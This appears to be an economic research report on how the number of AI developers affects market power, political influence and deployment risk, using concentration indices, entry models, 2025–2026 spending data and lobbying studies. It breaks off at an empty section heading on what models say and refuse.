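# Market Fragmentation Among AI Developers: Its Effects on Concentrated Power and Deployment Risk

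## Fragmentation, concentrated power and deployment risk: what the terms mean

Market fragmentation is the division of a market among many firms, none of which has a large share. In this report, the firms are AI developers, meaning organisations that train their own general-purpose AI models. People disagree about whether it is better to have many developers or few. One view is that many developers check one another, because no single company can dictate terms as long as customers and governments can take their business elsewhere. The opposing view is that competition among many developers rewards haste, because a company that stops to test its system loses ground to one that doesn't.

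Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues for more competition, meaning a market that new firms can enter easily and in which no firm has outsized power over the others. One reason is safety, because a few developers building nearly identical systems would share the same weaknesses. Corrigan points to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, fragmentation moves resources from safety to speed and raises the chance of catastrophe, a result that favours fewer firms.

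These claims are mostly about two different outcomes, who ends up with power and how much harm new systems do. Both claims can be true of the same market, in which case the disagreement is over how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

### Developers and their suppliers

OpenAI is an AI developer, but a software company that pays for access to OpenAI's models and sells a legal assistant built on them is not. A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, has a model at or close to the highest capability available. A fringe developer has a small market share and trails the frontier. An example is a start-up with 1% of the market whose best model is about as capable as the leaders' models were two years earlier.

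Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Corrigan notes that a firm using such a model can skip the most expensive stage of training and adapt the existing model instead. So open-weight models can multiply the number of AI products without adding any AI developers.

Developers are in the middle of a supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, put firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC, which design and make chips, far upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure buy chips and rent out computing power ("compute"). Developers use the compute to train models, and application firms turn the models into products. Many companies do several of these jobs. Google, in Corrigan's account, operates at every level, while Anthropic trains models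 and runs a chatbot but relies largely on other firms' computing infrastructure. A fragmented set of developers can therefore depend on very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that concentration rises steeply towards the chip end of the chain.

### Market power and concentrated power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above cost or to exclude rivals. A cloud company that trains its own models uses market power to exclude a rival when it refuses to sell compute to a competing developer. Economists often measure power over prices with the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by price. A developer that charges $10 for work that costs it $4 in compute has a Lerner index of 0.6.

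That markup may not mean a large profit. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, point out that in industries with large fixed costs and low marginal costs, competition can drive the price down to average total cost and still leave it far above marginal cost. Training a model is a large fixed cost, so the developer charging $10 might be barely recovering its upfront costs.

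Concentrated power is broader than market power. It means that a few people or organisations can decide important outcomes without effective checks, whether through markets, politics or force. A company could dominate accounting software, and overcharge for it, without deciding much outside accounting. A developer whose models ran a country's tax office and air defences, and which could switch them off at will, would hold concentrated power even if it charged almost nothing. Market power and concentrated power are connected, though. Akimitsu, drawing on the economist Luigi Zingales, describes a loop in which market power gives a firm money to spend on political influence and profits worth defending with it, and that influence then protects the firm's market position.

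### Deployment risk and the reasons to hurry

Deployment risk is the chance and size of harm from putting an AI system into use, including harm from releasing it too early. A coding agent that occasionally deletes its customers' files carries deployment risk, and three more months of testing might remove most of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists competition itself as a risk because a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. One anonymous expert in the study expects firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. According to another comment in the study, however, developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash that would follow.

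How strongly that backlash restrains a developer depends on who is harmed. External harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and the developer does not pay for it. For example, if criminals use a newly released model to break into a hospital's network, the patients are harmed, and the developer pays nothing unless a court intervenes.

Developers can also impose losses on each other. In its account of *The AGI Race*, UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, explains that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe at any developer as wiping out the stakes of all of them. With three identical developers, each one considers only a third of the loss that its haste inflicts on the industry. The model leaves out losses to the rest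 of the world, so each developer would consider at most a third of the total loss.

The opposing incentive is first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share or capability from releasing before rivals. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* names several possible sources, including user data that improves the product, customers who find it hard to switch, and models that help to improve themselves. In Gan's example, three developers compete for a commercial prize, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning if they all arrive together. If one arrives a year before the other two, its chance rises to 55%. Gan chose the strength of this effect so that the developers in the model would race as hard as the scenario assumed, and nobody has measured it. However, the OECD finds that models stay among the best available for their price for only a few months, which suggests that some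 leads are not worth the rush to get them.

When each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, economists predict their choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two developers have each finished a model and can either test it for three months or release it now. The numbers below are invented profits, with developer A's first.

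| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A releases now** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B tests, A earns 13 by releasing and 10 by testing. If B releases, A earns 7 by releasing and 4 by testing. So A releases either way, and B does the same for the same reason. Each earns 7, though both would have earned 10 by testing. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because of its rival and both end up worse off than if neither had. A common rule, meaning a minimum level of safety or a limit on speed that binds every developer at once, would let each earn 10.

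But it's easy to change the numbers so that the problem disappears. Suppose a developer that releases without testing loses another 4 from lawsuits and departing customers. Releasing now then earns 9 against a rival that tests and 3 against one that doesn't, so testing is the better choice in both cases and no rule is needed. If strangers bear that extra loss instead, the developer's payoffs are the same as in the original table, and the race continues. Much of the disagreement about fragmentation is over which table describes the industry.

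Extra competitors do not make things worse in every model. Polborn (2025) analyses a contest in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, which fits the fear of the hastiest developer, but additional players reduce recklessness. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race*, which makes different assumptions and finds that more firms mean more risk.

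### How to measure fragmentation

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, the index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms. Antitrust authorities use percentages, so their maximum is 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US rules for judging mergers, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

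An HHI is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of firms, which is 1 divided by the HHI (calculated with market shares as fractions). This equals the actual number of firms when all are the same size. The US threshold of 1,800 is equivalent to about 5.6 equal-sized firms.

If ten developers each have 10% of the market, the HHI is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the effective number is 10. If one developer has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the HHI is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, and the effective number is about 3.1. There are still ten companies, but by this measure the market is about as concentrated as one with three equal firms. The HHI is also the probability that the same developer made two sales picked at random, which is 10% in the even market and 32.5% in the lopsided one.

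Squaring the shares is a choice, and it gives big firms a lot of weight. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, set out a family of measures that differ only in how much weight they put on the number of firms and how much on the evenness of their shares. Applied to the two markets above, their formula gives:

| Measure | Ten firms with 10% each | One with 55%, nine with 5% |
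|---|---|---|
| Plain count of firms | 10 | 10 |
| Count and evenness weighted equally | 10 | 5.3 |
| Effective number (1/HHI) | 10 | 3.1 |
| Largest firm only | 10 | 1.8 |

The choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend. Using employment data, Ahern and colleagues found that the effective number of firms in the average US industry fell by 40% between 1990 and 2013. On the measure that gives equal weight to the number of firms and how even they are in size, the effective number rose by 6.7% from 1990 to 2020.

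People who call AI development fragmented may mean one of three things. The first is that there are many developers, a count that rises whenever a start-up trains a model, however few people use it. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but only 8 had a model among the best for its price. The second is that market shares are even. The third is that the capability gap between the best developer and the runner-up is small, which neither the count nor the HHI measures. A market split equally between two developers has an effective number of 2 whether their models are a week or two years apart.

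The gap between firms can greatly affect how they behave. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at its own steady rate. They describe a pattern of restraint in which the firm behind always races. The firm ahead advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The number of firms is fixed in this model, but each firm's behaviour depends on whether it is ahead, behind or level.

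Even the market shares are uncertain, since they depend on how one defines the market and what one counts (revenue, usage, compute). Akimitsu puts the HHI for the use of frontier models near 1,150, or 8.7 effective firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the HHI for model providers at 2,086 in early 2026, or 4.8 effective firms, and calls this "moderately concentrated", though it is highly concentrated under the current US threshold. Akimitsu's figure is below that threshold. The size of this disagreement supports the OECD's statement that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. When shares are hard to measure, or when there is a wide gap between the significant competitors and the rest, the Department of Justice's guideline suggests simply counting the significant competitors.

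### Splitting resources and adding them

Suppose four developers have 250,000 AI chips each, a million in all. If a court splits each company in two, there will be eight developers with 125,000 chips each. If four new developers enter the market instead, each with 250,000 newly made chips, there will also be eight developers, but they will have two million chips in total. If market shares are proportional to chip holdings, the effective number of firms rises from four to eight in both cases, and the HHI is the same.

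The number of rival developers can rise by splitting the industry's existing resources or by adding new resources. Splitting makes every developer smaller and leaves total resources unchanged, while adding increases the total and leaves existing developers the same size. The same distinction applies to talent. A start-up staffed by a rival's engineers splits the existing pool of researchers, while one that trains new people adds to it.

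Economic models tend to assume one case or the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study splitting, where the industry has a fixed pool of resources and fragmentation shifts those resources towards speed. Gan studies adding, where each developer keeps its own compute and technology however many others there are. An added developer may also bring a danger of its own, so Gan calculates the risk both with the industry's total hazard held constant at a given pace of research and with each new developer adding to it. A result from the splitting case may not hold in the adding case, because the size of each developer also matters. In *The AGI Race*, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are.

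Real events usually mix splitting and adding. A forced breakup is close to pure splitting, and Corrigan says that much of the original company's capacity to develop AI would survive in the wider economy. A developer in another country with its own chip factories and engineers would be close to pure adding. A new company in California is mostly splitting at first if it hires from the incumbents and rents compute that they would otherwise have rented. It becomes a case of adding a few years later if its investors pay for data centres and chips that nobody would otherwise have built.

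## What sets the number of AI developers

A company trains its own models if it expects them to earn more than they cost to develop. Most of the development cost is fixed, so it is the same whether the model gets a thousand customers or a hundred million. Each new developer takes sales from the others and pushes prices down, so at some point the next one would lose money by entering. Economists use that break-even point to predict how many firms a market can support.

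### Entry with a fixed cost

The usual starting point is a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. If total sales are Q, the price is a − bQ, where a is the price at which customers stop buying and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit. Each unit costs c to supply, so a firm that sells q units earns (a − bQ − c) × q before paying its fixed cost.

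Each firm increases q until selling one more unit would add nothing to its earnings, because the lower price on its other sales would cancel the gain. When all n firms have done this, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a markup of (a − c)/(n + 1) over cost. Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns:

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

Entry stops when this equals the fixed cost, F.

Suppose customers stop buying AI output at $10 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). A million tokens cost $2 to supply, and the price falls by $1 for every extra quadrillion tokens sold in a year. Each developer then earns 64/(n + 1)² billion dollars a year, and the number of developers depends on what it costs to stay in the business:

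| Fixed cost per developer, per year | Developers | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7 | $3 |
| $4 billion | 3 | $4 |
| $16 billion | 1 | $6 |

Growth in demand increases the number of developers. With four times as many customers and a fixed cost of $4 billion, the market supports seven developers instead of three.

The number of developers also depends on how hard they compete on price. Firms in Cournot's model keep a markup, which helps cover their fixed costs. In Bertrand competition, two firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supply. Neither then earns anything towards its fixed costs, so the market can support only one firm. A price war can therefore be a sign that there will be fewer developers later.

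*Neural Network Effects*, an INET article by the economist Anton Korinek about his paper with Jai Vipra, compared the AI market of October 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products push prices down to cost. Some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. But AI models are not identical products. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on demand for other companies' models. Such loyalty softens price competition and leaves room for more firms.

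### When firms choose the fixed cost

The calculation above treats the fixed cost F as given. John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), pointed out that firms often choose it. A soft-drink company can spend more on advertising to make customers prefer its product, and an AI developer can spend more on training. In a market four times as large, the same improvement in quality brings in four times as much extra revenue, so every firm spends more on quality. The fixed cost therefore grows with the market, and the larger market may not support any more firms.

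A simple version of Sutton's model has customers spend a total of S, however many firms there are, and choose between firms on quality and price. With n equal firms, each earns S/n² before fixed costs. A firm that makes its product 1% better than its rivals' raises its earnings by about 2(n − 1)²/n percent. Suppose the improvement raises its fixed cost by β percent. Firms keep improving until the extra earnings equal the extra cost, and they keep entering until F = S/n². Putting the two conditions together gives:

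2(n − 1)²/n = β

S has dropped out, so the size of the market no longer affects the number of firms. If β is 4.5, there are four firms whether the market is $160 billion or $640 billion. Each firm earns $10 billion in the smaller market and $40 billion in the larger one, and spends it all on quality. If quality is cheaper to improve, with β equal to 1, competition to spend more leaves only two firms.

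β is hard to measure for AI because quality has no natural unit. Demirer and colleagues warn that a one-point gain on their benchmark index may not mean the same thing at the bottom of the scale as near the top. But spending has clearly risen. Korinek and Vipra found that the computing power behind frontier models had grown about 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. Training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024, and many projections put the cost above a billion within a few years.

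Meanwhile, it has become much cheaper to match an old model. By October 2024, 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4, which was then 19 months old. The cost of entry is therefore rising at the frontier but falling for any fixed level of capability. Cournot's model with a modest fixed cost of entry, F, describes developers behind the frontier reasonably well. Sutton's fits the frontier better, since a developer there has to outspend its rivals again for the next model.

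### Feedback loops, copying and switching costs

Korinek and Vipra worry most that a developer's lead will reinforce itself. More users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. A capable model can also speed up research on its successor, a process they call an intelligence feedback loop.

Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways a firm can learn from its customers' data. If a coding assistant learns from one company's mistakes and improves for every customer, an entrant starts out behind in the whole market. If the assistant learns one company's code and habits, it improves only for that company, which then has a reason to stay. An entrant could still compete for customers who have never used an assistant.

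Whether feedback produces a lasting leader depends on how fast rivals copy. They can hire the leader's engineers, use its published ideas or train a model to imitate its model's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose feedback adds a fraction g to a developer's lead each year, and copying then removes a fraction k of the enlarged lead. The lead is multiplied each year by (1 + g)(1 − k). With invented values of 30% for g and 40% for k, a six-month lead shrinks to 4.7 months after one year and keeps shrinking. If AI-driven research raises g to 100%, the same lead grows to 7.2 months after one year and 8.6 after two. A market could therefore go from convergence to runaway leadership even if firms can copy each other as easily as before.

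In the data so far, copying has kept up with the leading developers. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open-weight models typically matched the benchmark scores of the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, within three to six months, and that the delay was getting shorter. These comparisons cover only publicly available models, so they would miss the lead of a developer that used a stronger model internally to speed up its research.

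Customers' reluctance to switch developers may be another barrier, but the evidence on it is contradictory. *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Anthropic's business customers have built its models into their core work and would find it extremely costly to leave. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that US businesses switch readily as new models come out, based on data from the payments company Ramp. The OECD expects switching to get harder as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, gain deeper access to companies' systems. Security concerns could then push customers towards large firms that sell models and security together.

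### Open-weight models as a way in

Open-weight models spare newcomers the most expensive stage of training, and they also let companies run models they didn't develop. Demirer and colleagues counted the companies selling access to models through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can buy output from hundreds of models. The number rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of newcomers running open-weight models. Some of these models were available from more than 20 companies each.

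That competition benefits customers but makes it harder for whoever paid for the training to recover the money. If 20 companies can run the same model, its price falls towards the cost of the computing. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models cost about 84% less than closed ones, weighted by usage. Closed models still had about 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter.

Many customers paid more for closed models that scored worse on benchmarks than open-weight ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to better and cheaper open-weight models would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. They suggest that customers may dislike the trouble of switching, trust familiar brands or avoid foreign models, though they cannot tell these reasons apart. Demirer and colleagues raise the possibility that benchmarks miss something customers care about,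 in which case part of the estimated saving is not real. Either way, an entrant can match the leaders' scores at a much lower price and still have trouble winning customers.

Open-weight developers therefore have to cover their fixed costs with little revenue. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts annual revenue in August 2026 at $400 million to $500 million for DeepSeek and $200 million to $300 million for Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers. By Sutton's logic, neither could fund frontier training from sales. They depend on investors, a parent company or a government to pay the difference, or on much cheaper ways to train.

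### Counting developers

The OECD counted 47 language-model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453 in the same period. Over three years, the number of developers with a model among the best for its price grew from 2 to 8. The OECD identifies those models by combining benchmark results into a quality score and finding the cheapest model at each level of quality every month. A small model can qualify by being very cheap, so some of the eight developers may be far behind the most capable ones.

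Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's public pages, including archived copies, and counted 43 model creators at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Of those 85 creators, 75 made open-weight models and 10 made closed ones. The number of closed-model creators had not grown since April, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a maturing market. The count is cumulative, so it would still include a company that had stopped training models, and it also includes some companies that only modified others' models. These figures are good evidence that some part of the market is easy to enter, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer can reach the frontier.

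The same data show that the lead changed hands often, but within a small group of developers. Anthropic had half of OpenRouter's tokens at its peak in early 2025. By the middle of the year Google had just over 40%, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. The ten models that accounted for about 60% of usage in December were all released after February. But Google and Anthropic together held more than half of usage until September.

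Demirer and colleagues also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to measure how many firms use more than one model. The share rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still concentrated over 90% of their usage on a single model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. For a firm that splits its usage 90 to 10, the effective number of models is only 1.2. Azure offered few models from developers other than OpenAI in those years, so the data show little about how firms divide their spending among rival developers.

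### Shares of spending and usage

The latest figures show that business spending on AI is growing and becoming more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on this spending, estimates that the market more than quadrupled in a year. According to the report's breakdown, given by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of the spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

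Based on these shares, the effective number of developers fell from about 3.5 to 2.5. In Cournot's model with a constant fixed cost, the number of developers should nearly double or more when the market quadruples. The fall fits Sutton's account better, though one year's change could have other causes, such as one developer's unusually good product. The figures come from estimates and a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, and Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic.

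Total revenue gives a similar picture. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026 and Anthropic's, according to press reports, at $65 billion. Figures from 凤凰网 for five smaller developers (ByteDance, xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot) add up to about $8 billion, counting xAI at its $2 billion target for the year. The calculation leaves out Google because its model revenue is mixed in with its cloud revenue, so the table below also shows the result if Google earned as much as OpenAI.

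| What the shares measure | Effective number of developers |
|---|---|
| Business spending on model access, 2025 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| US business spending on open-weight models, 2026 | 2.4 |
| Revenue of seven developers without Google, August 2026 | 2.2 |
| The same, if Google earned as much as OpenAI | 3.1 |

Even the open-weight part of the market is concentrated. According to 岳, Moonshot's Kimi models accounted for 61% of US business spending on open-weight models, and DeepSeek's accounted for 15%.

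CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and recommends vigilance rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation. The consultancy RBB Economics prepared the study, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology companies, sponsored it. The conclusion suits many of the association's members. In its summary of the findings, CCIA (2026) reports that the top place on a coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months and that 78% of companies use at least two families of models. It also reports that, on a service that sells software makers access to many models, the combined usage share of the three largest US developers fell from about 72% to 29% between June 2025 and June 2026.

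Price partly explains how the leaders can lose that much usage while gaining spending. In 岳's account of the Menlo figures, open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens that US businesses used but received 4% of the money. That gap matches their average prices, which were $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. The customers also differ. Demirer and colleagues note that OpenRouter attracts young companies and start-ups, and Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market.

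Usage shares better show which models people rely on, but spending shares are more useful for predicting entry and exit because that money pays for the next model. CCIA's finding that start-ups took 63% of revenue from AI applications in 2025 is about a different market, where a start-up can do well without training any models.

### Exit and the 2026 sell-off

Once a developer has paid to train a model, it will keep selling that model as long as customers pay more than the running costs. It decides whether to leave the market when it has to pay for the next model. A developer can therefore stop developing models without closing, either by letting its existing models age or by building on another developer's.

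Hiring deals have reduced the number of independent AI developers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own models, and paid for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August. Character.AI kept its product and began to rely more on models from other developers. All three start-ups continued to exist, but the industry lost three independent groups that might have competed with the leading developers.

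Larger developers also buy companies that use their models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google building, buying and investing in applications, which makes them competitors of start-ups that depend on their models. These deals don't change the number of developers at first, but they may reduce later entry, because an application company with many customers and its own data could plausibly start training models.

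Second-tier developers that stay at the frontier need a rich backer. 凤凰网 reports that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $350 million. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026.

That kind of backing became less certain in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). US senator Adam Schiff warned in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that opaque debt was financing the industry's expansion while companies' free cash flow was declining. AI spending by US businesses in Ramp's data still rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). But a market that quadruples in a year grows by about 12%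 a month, so a developer that borrowed expecting such growth would be in trouble at 1.65%.

Wheeler (2026) argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railroad era could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the US financial panic of 1873, railroads went bankrupt and financiers reorganised them into larger systems. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

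The entry calculation shows why developers that survive a fall in demand can gain from it. If half of the customers left the market with seven developers and a fixed cost of $1 billion, each developer would earn only $0.5 billion, too little to cover the fixed cost, so some would have to exit. With four left, each would earn $1.28 billion, more than before the fall in demand, and the price would have risen from $3 to $3.60.

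A developer's survival depends on whether it can pay the fixed cost through the bad years. The OECD thinks that large companies with their own data centres can cope better than smaller rivals with tighter financing and higher energy costs. That favours Google over even a very large developer that relies on outside money. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and enormous losses. Anthropic could still raise money a week after the November 5 fall, when investors were asking for more of its shares than it planned to sell, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

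Open-weight models limit how much a crash could concentrate the market. Princeton CITP suggests that the research behind them could be the asset that survives a bust and supports later innovation, much as bankrupt railroads left their track behind. A bankrupt developer's published models remain available for any company to run, but open-weight models would gradually fall behind the frontier unless somebody paid to train new ones.

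### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios that differ in how much capital it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models become. The capital requirement corresponds roughly to F in the entry calculation, and interchangeability to how intensely developers compete on price.

| | Interchangeable models | Distinct models |
|---|---|---|
| **Little capital needed** | Generic AI: many companies catch up with the frontier, and models are cheap | Specialized Frontiers: different developers lead in different fields |
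| **Much capital needed** | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell nearly the same product | Big AI: each generation costs more, and a few companies stay ahead |

Generic AI would have the most developers competing directly. Specialized Frontiers could have just as many developers, but a hospital choosing a medical model might find only one good supplier, so a count for the whole industry would overstate how much choice customers have. Big AI fits Sutton's description of a market in which spending on quality keeps the number of developers small. Brent Crude AI has the least stable finances, because developers pay for frontier training and then sell a product that customers can easily replace.

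The spending figures for 2026 look most like the Big AI scenario, but falling prices and how quickly open-weight models are catching up point towards interchangeable products. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' current valuations. If investors came to expect one of the other three scenarios, developers that depend on outside funding could run out of money before cheaper training allowed new developers to replace them.

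## How the number of developers affects who holds power

A developer with few rivals can overcharge its customers and lobby for laws that protect it. It can also influence what millions of people read and, in the extreme case, help someone take over a country. Adding developers reduces each of these kinds of power, but only up to a point, and that point is different for each kind.

### Prices and terms

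In the Cournot example above, most of the benefit to customers comes from the first few rivals. A single developer charges $6 per million tokens. A second developer brings the price down to $4.67, and a third brings it to $4. An eighth lowers it by only 11 cents, from $3 to $2.89.

Rivals limit the leading developer's power only to the extent that their models can replace the leader's. Suppose a company that sells a legal assistant would earn $100 million a year with the best model and $80 million with the next best, before paying for the model. The leader can charge the company up to $20 million more than the runner-up does. If the company would earn only $30 million with the runner-up's model, the leader could charge up to $70 million more. One more developer at the leader's level could eliminate that premium, while ten more at the runner-up's level would barely change it.

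Customers can bargain in the same way over other terms, such as how long a developer keeps their data and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model. Competition probably helps them less on these terms than on price, because anyone can compare prices but few customers can check whether a developer has deleted their data.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A developer with no rivals could keep its strongest systems for its own use instead of selling them, which would leave everyone else less capable by comparison.

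### Lobbying and political influence

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few firms organise more easily than many. A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it passed, so each would rather let the others pay. Suppose a law that shields AI developers from lawsuits is worth $1 billion to the industry and costs $100 million in lobbying. With four equal developers, each gains $250 million, so any one of them would pay the whole cost if it had to. With twenty, each gains $50 million, so none would pay unless they can agree to share the cost.

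In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) give another reason to expect more lobbying from concentrated industries, which applies even if firms coordinate perfectly. In their model, firms pay a regulator to keep outside competitors away. This protection makes the market more profitable, but the protected firms compete away part of the gain, and they keep more of it when there are fewer of them.

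The price in the model is A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, R is the amount of protection and Q is the firms' total output. Each unit costs 1 to make. The regulator counts the harm from protection as wR²/2, so a higher w means a more public-spirited regulator. It chooses the R that maximises the industry's profit minus this harm, and the firms' lobbying has to make up for the harm. The result is:

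R = 4(A − 1)/(9w − 4) with two competing firms

R = (A − 1)/(2w − 1) if the two merge

With A = 11 and w = 1, the merger raises protection from 8 to 10 and lobbying from 32 to 50. With ten competing firms, protection and lobbying would each be about 2.

To test the idea, Cowgill and colleagues collected data on about 15,000 mostly public US companies from 1999 to 2017. They added together the lobbying spending of companies that would later merge and compared the total before and after the merger. Two companies that spent $1 million each before merging and $2 million together afterwards would show no change. They also controlled for revenue, so that growth in the companies' size wouldn't explain the result.

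On average, a merger raised lobbying spending by about $140,000 a year. But something else, such as new foreign competition, might have led companies both to merge and to lobby. To address this, a second method predicted each company's mergers from the industries it started in, since mergers come in waves that hit some industries harder than others. This gave a larger but less precise estimate of about $300,000 a year. The estimates range from 15% to 35% of the merging companies' average lobbying spending. The increases were larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry.

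The results for trade associations come closest to testing Olson's argument, because an association's lobbying benefits all the firms in its industry. Each merger raised the associations' lobbying by $154,000 to $209,000 per half-year. Olson's argument predicts this increase, but so does the protection model, even if no firm relies on others to pay. For all the firms in an industry, the estimated increase was $223,000 per half-year with a full set of controls. With fewer controls, it was $100,000 and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. More spending doesn't necessarily mean more influence, and the study doesn't measure whether the extra lobbying changed any laws.

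The model assumes that all the firms want the same thing from the regulator. Cowgill and colleagues note that if a market leader lobbies for a rule and a challenger lobbies against it, a merger between them could reduce lobbying. AI developers have been divided over regulation in this way. In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed different approaches to it. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, OpenAI's president and investors funded Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which says it supports tighter rules.

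The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, as public opposition to data centres and concern about jobs grew. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed then lost. So a large political budget didn't guarantee influence.

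If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, much of the political money now spent on opposing sides would probably disappear. The industry might spend less on politics and still have more influence, because $5 million can achieve more unopposed than $10 million can against an equal sum. Disagreement between developers matters more in this case than their number, since twenty developers that all wanted the same liability shield would not check each other's influence.

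Developers in a fragmented market would also differ greatly in how much they lobby. Fortune (2026) reports that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million from Meta. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI. Meta still led the other large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals cover more than AI, but a company with a large lobbying office can easily turn it to a new subject, while a start-up has to build one first. In the data from Cowgill and colleagues, 84% of companies never lobbied, so many fringe developers could enter the market without lobbying the federal government.

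### What models say and refuse

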